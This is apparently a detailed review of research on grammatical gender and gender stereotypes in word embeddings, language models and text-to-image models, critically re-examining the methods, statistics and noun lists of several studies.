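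Grammatical gender also obscured similarities in meaning. The ten nearest neighbours of "trip" in English include "journey", but those of *gita* (trip) in the Italian embeddings were mostly feminine, like *gita* itself, and did not include the masculine *viaggio* (journey). After Gonen and colleagues neutralised the gender of the surrounding words, similarity in the Italian embeddings correlated slightly better with people's ratings of how related two words are, rising from 0.548 to 0.577 on one standard test.

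In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022) found that grammatical gender can distort measurements of bias. They tested their own correction on French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish, and it weakened the grammatical signal less in Polish and Spanish than in the other three. Even corrected scores may therefore reflect different amounts of leftover grammar, so comparing scores across languages is a poor way to decide which language's texts are more sexist.

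### Templates and Wikipedia sentences

In June 2026, Xiao and Li published what they describe as the first attempt to separate grammatical gender from gender stereotype in contextual embeddings. They used the language model GPT-5.3-mini to generate common nouns for things, removed by hand any that referred to people or animals or had unstable gender, and kept equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns. This left 5,988 nouns in Spanish and 5,998 in French.

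Xiao and Li put each noun into ten short template sentences with almost no content beyond a text mentioning or describing the thing. They also collected sentences containing the noun from Wikipedia. A template gives *luna* (moon) its feminine article and little else, while a Wikipedia sentence may describe the moon as soft or changeable, so the researchers expected the templates to give a purer grammatical direction. But a template can't remove every association, because it still contains the word *luna*, which the model's training has already linked to other words.

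They estimated the direction in three ways. The simplest was to take the difference between the average embeddings of the masculine and feminine nouns. Linear discriminant analysis, which Zhou and colleagues had used, finds the direction that best separates the two groups relative to the spread within each. A support vector machine finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between the groups, and the direction is perpendicular to that boundary.

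The models were BETO for Spanish, CamemBERT for French, and the multilingual mBERT and XLM-R for both, which makes six combinations of model and language. Xiao and Li estimated each direction from four fifths of the nouns and tested it on the rest. One score is the share of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things that disappears when they remove the direction. The other is the share of the gap that remains between the two forms of 100 occupations, such as *profesor* and *profesora* or *acteur* and *actrice*. The harmonic mean, twice the product of the two scores divided by their sum, is low if either score is low. (Some of the paper's formulas measure the gaps along the very direction that has just gone, where they would always be zero. The scores make sense only as gaps along a line between female and male words, which is how the paper defines the noun gap elsewhere.)

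| Method | Noun gap removed | Occupation gap kept | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

These figures are averages over all the models, both languages and both kinds of sentence. The best single result came from using BETO with templates and the difference of averages, which removed 98% of the noun gap and kept 92% of the occupation gap. Linear discriminant analysis kept the most of the occupation gap overall, but this alone doesn't show that it worked well, since a method that removed nothing would keep all of it.

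Xiao and Li think the simplest method won because averaging thousands of nouns cancels out their individual peculiarities, while the other two methods are more sensitive to noise. That may be right, but the test also favoured the simplest method. The test measures the gap between two group averages, and this method removes exactly the direction that joins them. This makes the averages coincide for the nouns used to estimate the direction and, with thousands of nouns, nearly coincide for the remaining fifth. The other methods remove a different direction and leave part of the gap.

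Making the two groups' averages equal may not remove all information about grammatical gender, because the groups can still differ in other ways, such as how widely their members are spread. Xiao and Li report the gaps, but not how well a classifier could still identify each noun's gender after the correction.

The occupation score is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much of the gap a perfect correction should keep. *Profesor* and *profesora* differ in grammatical gender, as do *hombre* and *mujer*, so part of the gap between the two words for teacher is grammatical and should disappear. In the invented example, removing exactly the right direction leaves only 64% of the gap along the line from *mujer* to *hombre*, even though the difference in sex is fully intact. A model that keeps 78% of the gap may therefore have lost none of the difference in sex, and one that keeps 92%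 may still contain some grammatical gender.

Xiao and Li conclude that templates give the purest grammatical direction. With the simplest method, templates removed slightly more of the noun gap in all six combinations, but Wikipedia sentences had the higher harmonic mean in three of them: both multilingual models in Spanish and XLM-R in French. The average harmonic mean over the six was 0.882 for templates and 0.876 for Wikipedia, a negligible difference. If ordinary sentences gave feminine nouns strong womanly connotations, the direction from Wikipedia should have picked up those connotations and removed more of the occupation gap. This happened in CamemBERT, which kept 73% of the occupation gap with Wikipedia and 78% with templates, but mBERT and XLM-R kept slightly more of the Spanish occupation gap with Wikipedia.

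Xiao and Li also tried giving less weight to nouns that lean strongly towards one sex, on the theory that these carry the most stereotype. This mostly weakened the correction. In BETO with Wikipedia sentences, for instance, it removed 83% of the noun gap instead of 97%, and kept only one percentage point more of the occupation gap. A likely reason is that they seem not to have removed grammar from the male and female words they used to measure the lean. By that measure, *mesa* in the invented example leans heavily and loses weight, while *maquillaje* doesn't lean at all and keeps its full weight, which is the reverse of what they intended.

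### Larger models

BETO, CamemBERT, mBERT and XLM-R are encoders, models that compute embeddings of text but are not designed to generate it. They are several years old and very small by current standards. Xiao and Li also point out that Spanish and French are closely related and both have two genders, so their results may not hold for German or Russian.

Results can also depend on which of the model's layers, the successive steps that compute its embeddings, a researcher examines. Schröter and Basirat (2025), in *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to identify the gender of nouns from each layer of mBERT in seven languages, including German, Italian and Russian. Gender was generally easiest to recover from layers 9 to 11 and somewhat harder to recover from the last layer, the only one Xiao and Li used. A correction that works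 on the last layer might therefore leave more grammatical gender in earlier ones. Gender was also easier to recover in Italian than in German or Russian, as one might expect, since Italian has two genders and the others have three. Classifiers trained on German or Russian did nearly as well on Italian as on their own language, so mBERT must represent masculine and feminine in partly the same way across languages.

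Generative models also share representations of gender across languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, which have about eight billion parameters each. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into a sum of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. One feature was among the most influential for identifying gender in all 15 of the studied languages that mark it. Setting a single gender feature to an extreme value during translation could often change the gender of words in the output, usually without affecting tense or number, though it sometimes turned the output into nonsense.

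Brinkmann and colleagues did not separate grammar from stereotype, though they warn that shared features could cause bias if two languages attach different connotations to the same grammatical category. A feature that is active for both *mesa* and *mujer* could reflect the article *la*, womanhood, or both. One test would be to change the feature while the model describes a bridge in Spanish. If only the adjective endings changed, the feature would be grammatical, but if the model replaced *robusto* (sturdy) with *elegante*, the feature would carry connotations as well.

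It is still unclear how well Xiao and Li's corrections would work in large generative models, or how much they would change what the models write. *Understanding or Memorizing?*, a study of German articles in language models, notes that nouns of the same gender can lie close together even if the model uses no rule about gender. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on their classifiers had much less effect on the model's output. A model whose embedding of *mesa* lies near that of *mujer* might still describe a table in Spanish just as it does in English.

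## The adjectives language models choose for nouns

Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024), in *What an Elegant Bridge*, tested whether grammatical gender affects what a language model writes. They had Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, describe things in ten languages and checked whether its adjectives depended on the nouns' genders. They then repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B. Both models came out in 2023 and are small by current standards, so the experiment is dated. It covered Bulgarian, Czech, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Italian, Latvian, Portuguese and Spanish, but not Russian.

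### From nouns to adjectives and back

Mihaylov and Shtedritski collected common nouns in each language, from 830 in Hindi to 2,919 in Italian, leaving out neuter ones. They prompted the model in the noun's language to describe the word with adjectives. The prompt included two sample answers. One described a bottle with adjectives including "sleek", "elegant" and "fragile", and the other described a stone as "strong", "cold" and "sturdy". They ran the prompt fifty times for each noun and kept the fifty most frequent adjectives.

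Google Translate then turned the adjectives into English, which removed gendered endings such as those of Spanish *bonito* and *bonita* (pretty). Mihaylov and Shtedritski replaced each English adjective with its static embedding and added the embeddings together, giving frequent adjectives more weight. They trained a classifier, a small neural network, to predict from this sum whether the noun was masculine or feminine, using 90% of a language's nouns for training and the rest for testing. They also trained classifiers on nine languages and tested them on the tenth.

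The classifier was right for 54% to 69% of nouns in the language it was trained on, and for 49% to 63% in a language it had not been trained on. Its average accuracy was slightly higher with Llama-2's adjectives than with Mistral's, at 65% against 62% in the training language and 59% against 58% in a new one.

### What chance would give

Mihaylov and Shtedritski write that they discarded nouns to leave equal numbers of masculine and feminine ones, on which a coin flip would be right half the time. However, their results for new languages don't fit equal numbers. In Latvian, the classifier was right for 81.2% of masculine nouns and 29.7% of feminine ones, which would give 55.5% overall if the numbers were equal. They report 51.7%, which is what the full list of 522 masculine and 701 feminine nouns would give. Weighting by the full list also reproduces the reported figure to within half a percentage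 point in the other nine languages.

When a list has more nouns of one gender than the other, a program can score above 50% by always answering with the more common gender. The last column below corrects for this by averaging the accuracy for masculine nouns and the accuracy for feminine nouns. Any method that ignores the adjectives scores 50% on this average.

| | Same language | New language | Always the commoner gender | New language, average of both genders |
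|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 68.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% | 62.1% |
| Czech | 59.0% | 60.6% | 63.0% | 57.1% |
| French | 56.5% | 54.8% | 64.0% | 53.8% |
| German | 60.0% | 58.6% | 53.6% | 59.6% |
| Greek | 69.0% | 60.6% | 53.3% | 61.6% |
| Hindi | 54.3% | 48.8% | 51.2% | 49.1% |
| Italian | 68.2% | 60.1% | 76.0% | 58.6% |
| Latvian | 62.6% | 51.7% | 57.3% | 55.5% |
| Portuguese | 62.0% | 62.8% | 63.4% | 62.7% |
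| Spanish | 63.3% | 58.8% | 51.0% | 58.4% |

Always choosing the more common gender would have beaten the classifier in six of the ten new languages, by 16 points in Italian. But the last column is above 50% everywhere except Hindi, so the adjectives carry some information about gender. This information is weak, giving about 58% right answers compared with 50% for random guessing. The 54% for Hindi within its own language comes from at most 83 test nouns, and random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

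### From prediction to bias

Mihaylov and Shtedritski conclude that the hypothesis behind the human bridge experiment applies to language models. The classifier predicts a noun's gender from the adjectives better than chance, but this shows that the model is biased by gender only if three other conditions hold. The English adjectives must contain no trace of grammatical agreement, they must differ because of the nouns' genders rather than their meanings, and the differences must relate to ideas about women and men.

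Translation may not remove every trace of gender agreement. A translation program can turn Spanish *guapo* into "handsome" and *guapa* into "pretty", though both are forms of one adjective. This effect was probably small in Spanish, because the sample answers in the Spanish prompt used masculine forms even though *botella* (bottle) and *piedra* (stone) are feminine, and the model likely copied those forms. Reducing the adjectives to lemmas before translating them would rule this effect out.

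It is harder to say whether the adjectives reflect ideas about women and men. Mistral used adjectives such as "intricate" and "desolate" mostly for feminine Spanish nouns, and adjectives such as "dedicated" and "brave" mostly for masculine ones. "Dedicated" and "brave" usually describe people, and the main analysis included nouns for people, such as "uncle" and "engineer". Removing these nouns hardly changed the average accuracy within a language, but accuracy in Spanish fell from 63% to 55%. Mihaylov and Shtedritski did not repeat the test on new languages with these nouns removed. Words for mothers and uncles have the expected gender in all ten languages, so including them would have made that test easier.

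Only one comparison involved people's own ideas of masculine and feminine. Mihaylov and Shtedritski checked a classifier trained on all ten languages against English speakers' judgments of nouns. It matched those judgments 55% of the time for Mistral and 65% for Llama-2. These percentages fit a test of just twenty nouns, with 11 and 13 right answers, and random guessing would get 13 or more right about one time in eight.

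The sample answers could also have influenced the German results. Bottle is feminine in German (*die Flasche*) and stone is masculine (*der Stein*), so a German version of the prompt would show the model an elegant, fragile feminine noun and a strong, sturdy masculine one, which is the pattern the experiment tested for. Accuracy for German was no higher than average, so any effect was probably small.

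### Meaning as the rival explanation

As in the invented language of clothes and tools, adjectives can predict gender simply because gender is related to meaning. *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* found that relationship using embeddings from languages without gender. The sum of a noun's English adjectives in Mihaylov and Shtedritski's test is much like such an embedding, since it roughly summarizes the noun's meaning. Their weighting increases the similarity. An adjective that appeared in 49 of the 50 answers counted about 34 times as much as one that appeared in 25, so the prediction relied mostly on the obvious adjectives. In the human experiment by Semenuks and colleagues, the first adjectives people gave showed no effect of gender.

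Meaning can also explain why the classifier works on new languages. *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* found that gender relates to meaning more similarly in closely related languages. French resembles Spanish and Italian more than Polish. All ten languages in the adjective test are Indo-European. Mihaylov and Shtedritski kept only nouns whose English translations were on lists of common German or Spanish words, so nouns with the same meanings recur across the languages. The word for the moon is feminine in French, Italian and Portuguese. A classifier trained on those languages could correctly label Spanish *luna* as feminine just because its adjectives are typical of the moon. Mihaylov and Shtedritski don't report removing translations of the test nouns from the training data.

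A single model also supplied the adjectives in all ten languages, so it may describe the moon in much the same way in each. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared the relations among 196 basic concepts in the embeddings of two multilingual models and found that they differed more between less closely related languages. Their study was not about gender, but it suggests that related languages may share descriptions as well as genders.

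The scores for individual languages only partly fit this explanation. Portuguese, with three close relatives in the training data, did best, and Hindi, with none, did worst. But Greek, which also has no close relatives among the ten languages, did almost as well as Portuguese, while French did poorly despite having close relatives.

Mihaylov and Shtedritski also measured directly how similar the languages were. For each adjective that the model used with at least 15 nouns in both of two languages, they calculated the share of those nouns that were masculine in each language, and took the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares. It was high among the Romance languages, Bulgarian, Czech and German, and low for Greek, Hindi and Latvian. A high score alone is weak evidence of similarity, because all the shares are positive. If the shares varied around 50% with a standard deviation of 15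 points, and those in one language were unrelated to those in the other, the expected similarity would still be about 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0225) = 0.92. Greek, Hindi and Latvian also had the shortest lists of nouns, so their shares were probably the least reliable, which would lower their scores.

A concept can have a gendered association in a model even without grammatical gender. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, measured how strongly twelve models associate about 100,000 English words and phrases with men or women. In all twelve, more abstract words and phrases were more strongly associated with men, though the average correlation was weak, at 0.17. When asked what a word brought to mind, both people and language models gave more male-associated answers for abstract words. This is the opposite of the grammatical pattern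 in many European languages, where abstract nouns tend to be feminine.

Testing the classifier on different nouns could show whether the model's adjectives follow a noun's gender or its meaning. Suppose a researcher trains the classifier on Spanish and tests it only on German nouns whose Spanish translations have the opposite gender. The German word for bridge, *Brücke*, is feminine, for example, while the Spanish word, *puente*, is masculine. If the adjectives follow meaning, those for *Brücke* will resemble those for *puente*, the classifier will wrongly predict "masculine", and its accuracy on such nouns will fall below 50%. If the adjectives follow gender, those for *Brücke* will resemble the adjectives for feminine Spanish nouns, and accuracy will rise above 50%.

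An easier check is to ask the same model for adjectives in English and use them to predict the Spanish genders. If the English adjectives predict gender as well as the Spanish ones did, Spanish grammar probably contributed nothing. Mihaylov and Shtedritski ran neither check. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* found almost no link between gender and adjectives in Wikipedia text after controlling for meaning, and the same may well be true of a model trained on such text.

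### What later papers made of it

Saeed and colleagues mistakenly credit Mihaylov and Shtedritski three times with finding that language models call a feminine bridge (*die Brücke*) "beautiful" or a masculine one (*el puente*) "strong". Mihaylov and Shtedritski mention these descriptions only to explain what German and Spanish speakers might say, following Boroditsky's experiment. Their text, tables and appendix report no adjectives that a model gave for a bridge, and their charts of adjectives combine many nouns. The closest examples are the elegant bottle and the strong stone in the prompt, which Mihaylov and Shtedritski supplied themselves.

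Xiao and Li describe the adjective test's accuracy of 54% to 69% as high, which overstates it. However, they take this result as a sign that topics and habitual word combinations affect how models represent nouns, an interpretation close to the rival explanation.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the adjective test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Xiao and Li's experiment is the closest later work, but it measured embeddings in older models that don't generate text. It is still unclear, as it was to Mihaylov and Shtedritski, whether larger models would show similar effects.

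### *El* or *la* before an English noun

People who speak both Spanish and English often put a Spanish article before an English noun, as in *Ya estamos en el plane* ("We are already on the plane"). They have to choose between *el* and *la*, although "plane" has no gender. Abel Cruz (2023) gave 34 bilinguals 80 such sentences with the article missing. In *Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?*, Ferrazzo (2025) gave the same sentences to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and told it to answer as a Spanish–English bilingual. Ferrazzo ran the test 34 times, to match the number of bilinguals, and then repeated the whole procedure.

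Half the nouns referred to people, such as "niece" and "king", and for these the model chose the article that matched the person's sex 99% of the time. The table shows how often the article it chose for a thing matched the grammatical gender of the noun's Spanish translation.

| Spanish translation | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 89% | 96% |
| Feminine, with a typical ending, such as *frontera* (border) | 55% | 88% |
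| Feminine, without one, such as *miel* (honey) | 70% | 73% |

Cruz wanted to know which article speakers use, and a bilingual who says *el border* isn't making a mistake. The model matched the Spanish gender 88% of the time, and people matched it 55% of the time. Ferrazzo writes that the model outperformed people, but by Cruz's standard it imitated them poorly. When the translation had the typical feminine ending, the model matched the Spanish gender more often, while people matched it less often.

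The experiment shows that the gender of a Spanish word can affect what a model writes next to an English one. It provides no evidence about connotations, because the model needs only the gender of *mesa* to put *la* before "table".

### What a human test can show about a model

Psychologists ask people for adjectives because they can't observe directly how people think of bridges. Inferring thoughts from the answers is hard with people and harder with a model. In *Evaluating the language abilities of humans vs large language models*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) warn against assuming that a task which reveals an underlying ability in people reveals the same ability in a model. They also criticise researchers who call a model human-like without comparing it with humans. Ferrazzo included a human comparison, but Mihaylov and Shtedritski did not ask speakers of their ten languages to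 describe the same nouns, and the human result they set out to extend had already failed to replicate.

Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, distinguish competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it. They accept language tests as measures of a model's performance, but not as evidence that it has competence like a person's. On this view, a well-controlled adjective test could show that a model describes bridges as more elegant in German than in Spanish, but not that it thinks of them as womanly. That may be enough for studying bias, since readers encounter only the descriptions.

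Repeated runs of a model are also a poor substitute for a group of people. Lang, Kretzschmar and Hansen (2025), in *Using LLMs for experimental stimulus pretests in linguistics*, asked 132 people whether they associated 116 German words for people with a man, a woman or neither, collecting 33 answers per word. They also asked GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 about each word 33 times. GPT-4o's totals were similar to people's. Its most frequent answer was "man" for 31 words, "woman" for 16 and "neither" for 69, while people's was "man" for 39, "woman" for 11 and "neither" for 65, with one tie.

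Individual answers varied much more among people than among runs of the same model. People agreed unanimously on only two words, *Gangster* (a man) and *Lebewesen* (living being, neither), whereas each model gave the same answer all 33 times for most words. Lang and colleagues had set the models' randomness to its minimum, which explains much of this consistency. Still, 33 runs of one model don't show how much speakers differ.

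The smaller, eight-billion-parameter Llama mostly chose "man" for 111 of the 116 words and "neither" for none. Thirty of the words are grammatically feminine, so it must have associated at least 25 feminine words with men. The 70-billion-parameter version's totals were much closer to people's. Mistral-7B is about the size of the smaller Llama, so its adjectives may be a poor guide to those of larger models.

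Another problem is that a model might call *die Brücke* elegant because it has learned the story that German speakers describe bridges this way, which books and websites have retold for two decades. Testing less famous nouns would avoid this. One advantage of models over human subjects is that a researcher can ask the same model about a bridge in both German and Spanish, whereas speakers of the two languages grow up with different bridges as well as different grammars.

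## Images generated from nouns whose grammar and stereotype conflict

A text-to-image model, a program that makes a picture from a written description (the prompt), usually has to draw a guard as a man or a woman, while a language model can describe a guard without mentioning sex. Pictures generated from gender-divergent nouns can therefore show whether grammar or stereotype had more influence. For example, *une sentinelle* ("a guard") is grammatically feminine, but most people expect a guard to be a man.

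In most text-to-image models, a text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings. These guide an image generator, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Embeddings reflect grammatical agreement as well as meaning, so the feminine article before *sentinelle* could affect the picture.

### The GRAMVIS experiment

Saeed and colleagues built a test called GRAMVIS from 200 gender-divergent nouns, 40 each in French, Spanish, Italian, German and Russian. Of these, 111 are feminine with male stereotypes, such as German *Autorität* (authority), and 89 are masculine with female stereotypes, such as German *Wildfang* (tomboy). The researchers chose some nouns by hand, had four language models suggest more, and checked the genders in Wiktionary. Five annotators then judged whether people associate each noun's English meaning with men, women or neither. A noun stayed on the list if at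 least three annotators chose the opposite of its grammatical gender.

The researchers put each noun into four prompt templates, which asked for a picture of one person at work, focused on a task, smiling, or outdoors. They also translated the nouns into English and Chinese, whose nouns have no grammatical gender, to see what the models produced without it. In April 2025 they ran the prompts on Flux 1.1 Pro, Ideogram v3 and DALL-E 3, generating four images per prompt. The 200 nouns, each in three versions (the original language, English and Chinese), yielded 28,800 images.

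Three other models that answer questions about pictures (BLIP-2, LLaVA and Qwen-VL) classified each image as male, female or neither. An image counted as male or female if at least two models agreed. The percentages leave out the "neither" images, which made up 5.1% of the images from the gendered languages, 2.5% of those from Chinese and 0.4% of those from English. The classifications matched human judgment for more than 93% of a sample of 500 images. Generated people are usually easy to classify. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of hospital jobs, sorted about 15,000 images by hand and replaced only 68, mostly because they showed two people or nobody.

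### Results by language and model

The table gives the percentage of men in the images. The masculine nouns in the table all have female stereotypes, and the feminine nouns all have male stereotypes. Each figure is a simple average of the percentages that Saeed and colleagues report. The English and Chinese figures in each language's row are for translations of that language's nouns.

| | Masculine nouns: English | Chinese | Original | Feminine nouns: English | Chinese | Original |
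|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 18% | 69% | 72% | 83% | 58% |
| Spanish | 21% | 31% | 78% | 69% | 84% | 58% |
| Italian | 27% | 35% | 75% | 67% | 81% | 68% |
| German | 23% | 32% | 82% | 64% | 81% | 61% |
| Russian | 25% | 45% | 66% | 55% | 71% | 66% |
| Flux | 14% | 20% | 82% | 78% | 76% | 64% |
| Ideogram | 14% | 21% | 68% | 68% | 83% | 58% |
| DALL-E 3 | 40% | 56% | 71% | 51% | 81% | 65% |
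| All | 23% | 32% | 74% | 65% | 80% | 62% |

Images generated from masculine nouns showed men 51 percentage points more often than images generated from the nouns' English translations. The increase was statistically significant in all 15 combinations of language and model, and ranged from 20 points for DALL-E 3 in Russian to 76 for Flux in Spanish.

The share of women in the images was only 3 percentage points higher for feminine nouns than for their English translations, and 18 points higher than for their Chinese ones. (The abstract gives the English share as 28%, but the results table gives 35%, which fits the 3-point rise to 38%.) The difference from English was significant in seven of the 15 combinations of model and language, but in three of those seven the share of women fell, by 28 points for DALL-E 3 in German, 25 for DALL-E 3 in Russian and 10 for Flux in Italian. The largest effect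 in the expected direction was a 38-point rise for Flux in French.

Saeed and colleagues suggest that grammar has more influence in languages with more training data. They count French, Spanish and German among these, but not Italian and Russian. The averages fit this, but the study covers only five languages, and each has its own list of nouns. The choice of nouns may matter more than the amount of training data.

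### If the model lost the noun's meaning

These results could partly arise without any influence from grammar. If a model can't interpret French *bas-bleu* (bluestocking), an old word for an intellectual woman, it can use only the rest of the prompt, which describes a person at work. If it usually draws a man when the prompt doesn't indicate gender, such failures would produce roughly the results above. The share of men would rise steeply for the masculine nouns, because their English translations mostly produced women, and would hardly change for the feminine nouns, because their translations mostly produced men already.

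However, loss of meaning can't explain everything. In English, the feminine nouns produced 65% men and the masculine ones 23%, a gap of 42 percentage points. A model that had lost the nouns' meanings would treat the two lists alike, so the gap would shrink to zero. In the original languages it reversed, with the masculine nouns producing 74% men and the feminine ones 62%. Loss of meaning could account for 42 points of this 54-point change, but the other 12 need a cause that pushes the two lists in opposite directions, and grammatical gender is the obvious candidate.

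The 12 points are a minimum for grammar, because the models probably kept some of the meaning, and grammar would first have had to overcome that. Suppose that a share *k* of the English difference between the lists survives, and that grammar moves the masculine nouns *g* points towards men and the feminine nouns *g* points towards women. Then

men for masculine nouns = 68 − 21*k* + *g* = 74

men for feminine nouns = 68 + 21*k* − *g* = 62

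where 68 is the midpoint of the two results and 21 is half of the English gap. Both equations give *g* = 6 + 21*k*. Grammar therefore moved each list by 6 points if the models lost all of the meaning and by 27 if they kept all of it.

Whatever the value of *k*, the midpoint rose from 44% men in English to 68% in the original languages. Feminine nouns can't have caused this general shift towards men, but it could come from a default to men, masculine words elsewhere in the prompts, or masculine grammar having a stronger effect than feminine grammar.

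The reversal varied by model and language. Masculine nouns produced more men than feminine nouns did in 12 of the 15 combinations. The exceptions were DALL-E 3 in Russian, Flux in Italian and Ideogram in French. The gap was about 20 percentage points in German and Spanish, but in Russian the share of men was 66% for both lists, so the Russian results can be explained without any influence from grammar.

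The reversal also compares different nouns, so some of it could be due to chance. If the share of men varies from noun to noun with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the gap is about 4 points. A gap of 12 points would then be unlikely to arise by chance alone, but its size would be quite uncertain.

To check whether the kinds of nouns on the lists explained the results, Saeed and colleagues repeated the analysis within categories such as occupations and personal traits. By the same simple average, 26% of the images for masculine occupations showed men in English and 68% did in the original languages, compared with 73% and 62% for feminine occupations. The order still reverses, but the gap in the original languages is only 6 points, and only 15 of the 89 masculine nouns are occupations.

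The most striking result in this analysis is a 94-point rise in the share of images showing men for Spanish masculine occupations with Flux. The percentages for that group are consistent with 32 images per image model, which would mean two nouns, probably *modelo* (model) and *modelaje* (modelling). *El modelo* means a male model and *la modelo* a female one, so an image of a man is correct for a prompt containing *un solo modelo*.

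The Chinese results count against the simplest version of the rival explanation, that the models understand only English. The Chinese prompts for the feminine nouns produced 80% men and those for the masculine nouns 32%, an even larger gap than in English. But these prompts contained translations of the nouns' meanings, which may be much easier to interpret than *bas-bleu*.

### Gender elsewhere in the prompt

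In the five languages other than English, the templates mark gender in words besides the noun, although Saeed and colleagues say that the noun's grammatical gender is the only signal of gender in their prompts. A French prompt for a masculine noun asks for the face *d'un seul* ("of a single") noun that is *engagé au travail* ("engaged at work") and *représenté par un humain* ("represented by a human"). For a feminine noun, these words become *d'une seule*, *engagée* and *représentée*, so the template marks gender four times besides the noun. The German prompts also have *seine Aufgabe* ("his task") for masculine nouns and *ihre Aufgabe* ("her task") for feminine ones.

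French requires these words to agree with the noun, so the prompts are a fair test of what happens when somebody asks for *une sentinelle* in an ordinary sentence. But they don't reliably show whether the noun itself has a womanly connotation. A model could draw a woman just because *seule* and *engagée* often describe women in its training text.

The prompts are also unbalanced, because even the feminine versions contain masculine words for a person, such as French *un humain* and *un individu*, Italian *un essere umano* and German *einem Menschen*. Only the masculine prompts are therefore consistent in gender. This could help explain both the weak effect of feminine nouns and the general shift towards men.

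The meaning of the words for "human" might matter too. The paper gives two versions of the first English template, one that asks for "a single human representing" the noun and one that leaves out "human". If the researchers used the shorter version, the French prompts mention a human but their English counterparts don't.

One of the four templates could help separate these influences. It is a prompt for a close-up that illustrates the noun's characteristics outdoors. In French, only the article *un* or *une* agrees with the noun, and in Russian, which has no articles, no word does. If the effect of grammar were just as strong with this template as with the others, the other templates' adjectives and participles would probably not be the cause. Saeed and colleagues don't report results by template.

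A plural prompt would be a cleaner test. In *des sentinelles au travail* ("guards at work"), only the noun itself indicates its gender, because French plural articles are the same for both genders. If this prompt still produced more women than a similar one with a masculine noun for a guard, such as *gardes*, the difference would have to come from what the model has learned about the nouns.

A test with made-up nouns would measure the opposite. Because an invented word has no meaning, pictures from masculine and feminine versions of the same prompt would show how far agreement moves the model from its default. Nobody seems to have tried either test on the GRAMVIS models.

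### Problems with the nouns

Several nouns on the masculine list aren't masculine. French *sage-femme* (midwife), *grisette* (a young working-class woman) and *starlette* (starlet) are feminine in standard French, but the list has them with *un*. Italian *ninfa* (nymph) is also feminine, and German *Luder* (an insult for a woman) is neuter. In a masculine template, these nouns produce ungrammatical prompts such as *un singolo ninfa*, and any men in the pictures must be due to the words around the noun. The list also puts the feminine article *la* before the masculine Spanish nouns *amor* (love) and *encanto* (charm), which may be harmless, since the masculine template supplies the right article. Three nouns appear twice: *Tratsch* (gossip) in German, *spia* (spy) in Italian and *vigilancia* (surveillance) in Spanish.

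The lists were supposed to exclude nouns with a partner of the other gender, because choosing between the two forms tells the reader the person's sex. But the feminine list includes *boxeadora*, a woman boxer, whose male counterpart is *boxeador*. It also includes *la policía*, which can mean the police force, but *una sola policía* would normally mean a policewoman. The Italian masculine list includes *il badante*, a male care worker, whose female counterpart is *la badante*. For these nouns, an image that matches the grammatical gender is a correct response to the prompt, not evidence of bias.

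Other nouns don't refer to people. Only five of the 18 masculine Russian nouns do, including those for "hairdresser" and "designer". The rest are words such as *balet* (ballet), *parfjum* (perfume) and *ujut* (cosiness). It isn't clear what a portrait of one person who embodies the essence of a perfume should look like, or why that person's sex would be evidence about stereotypes. The Russian templates also need the noun in the genitive case, so most of the Russian prompts were ungrammatical if the researchers inserted the forms on their list unchanged. This, along with the missing articles, might be why Russian showed no reversal.

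The English translations of such nouns can refer to people. "A gossip" is a person who gossips, but French *commérage* is only the talk. The English prompt therefore describes a person whom many people imagine as a woman, while the French prompt describes the face of a piece of gossip. Similarly, the list has "police officer" for Italian *polizia* and "firefighter" for German *Feuerwehr* (fire brigade).

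Some of the masculine nouns refer to women by definition. The list's explanations are "teenage girl" for *Backfisch*, "ugly woman" for *laideron* and "female demon" for *succube*. If the English prompts used these explanations, they explicitly described women, and the 23% of men in English understates how many men the stereotype alone would produce. A model could easily misinterpret *Backfisch*, an old-fashioned word that can also mean fried fish, or *canon*, which usually means a cannon but is listed as meaning an attractive person.

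The annotators came from the Middle East, Europe, North America and East Asia and judged the meanings in English, so their answers don't show what French speakers associate with *vigie* (lookout) or *estafette* (military messenger). A noun also needed only three votes out of five, so about 21% of the nouns would have passed even if all five annotators had chosen at random among "male", "female" and "neither". Still, the English images suggest that the lists broadly match stereotypes in the models, with the partial exception of DALL-E 3, which drew 40% men for one list and 51% for the other.

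These problems don't rule out an effect of grammar. Someone could test for one by excluding the faulty nouns and checking whether the reversal remains. Until then, the 12-point gap is reasonable evidence that a prompt's grammar can affect who appears in the picture, but a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

### How DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts

DALL-E 3's odd results may have more to do with the language model GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 turned a user's request into a more detailed prompt before DALL-E 3 generated an image. In early tests, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI therefore tuned the rewriting to specify more diverse people when the request left this open.

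This would explain why DALL-E 3 came closest to equal numbers of men and women in English. It would also make English a misleading baseline. If the rewriting had already raised the share of women for "guard" to about half, *Wache* could produce fewer women than "guard" even if its feminine gender didn't push the model towards men. With Chinese as the baseline instead, feminine nouns raised DALL-E 3's share of women in all five languages, by about 4 to 25 points. Saeed and colleagues similarly suggest that developers have worked harder to reduce bias in English, but they note that they can't prove this from their data.

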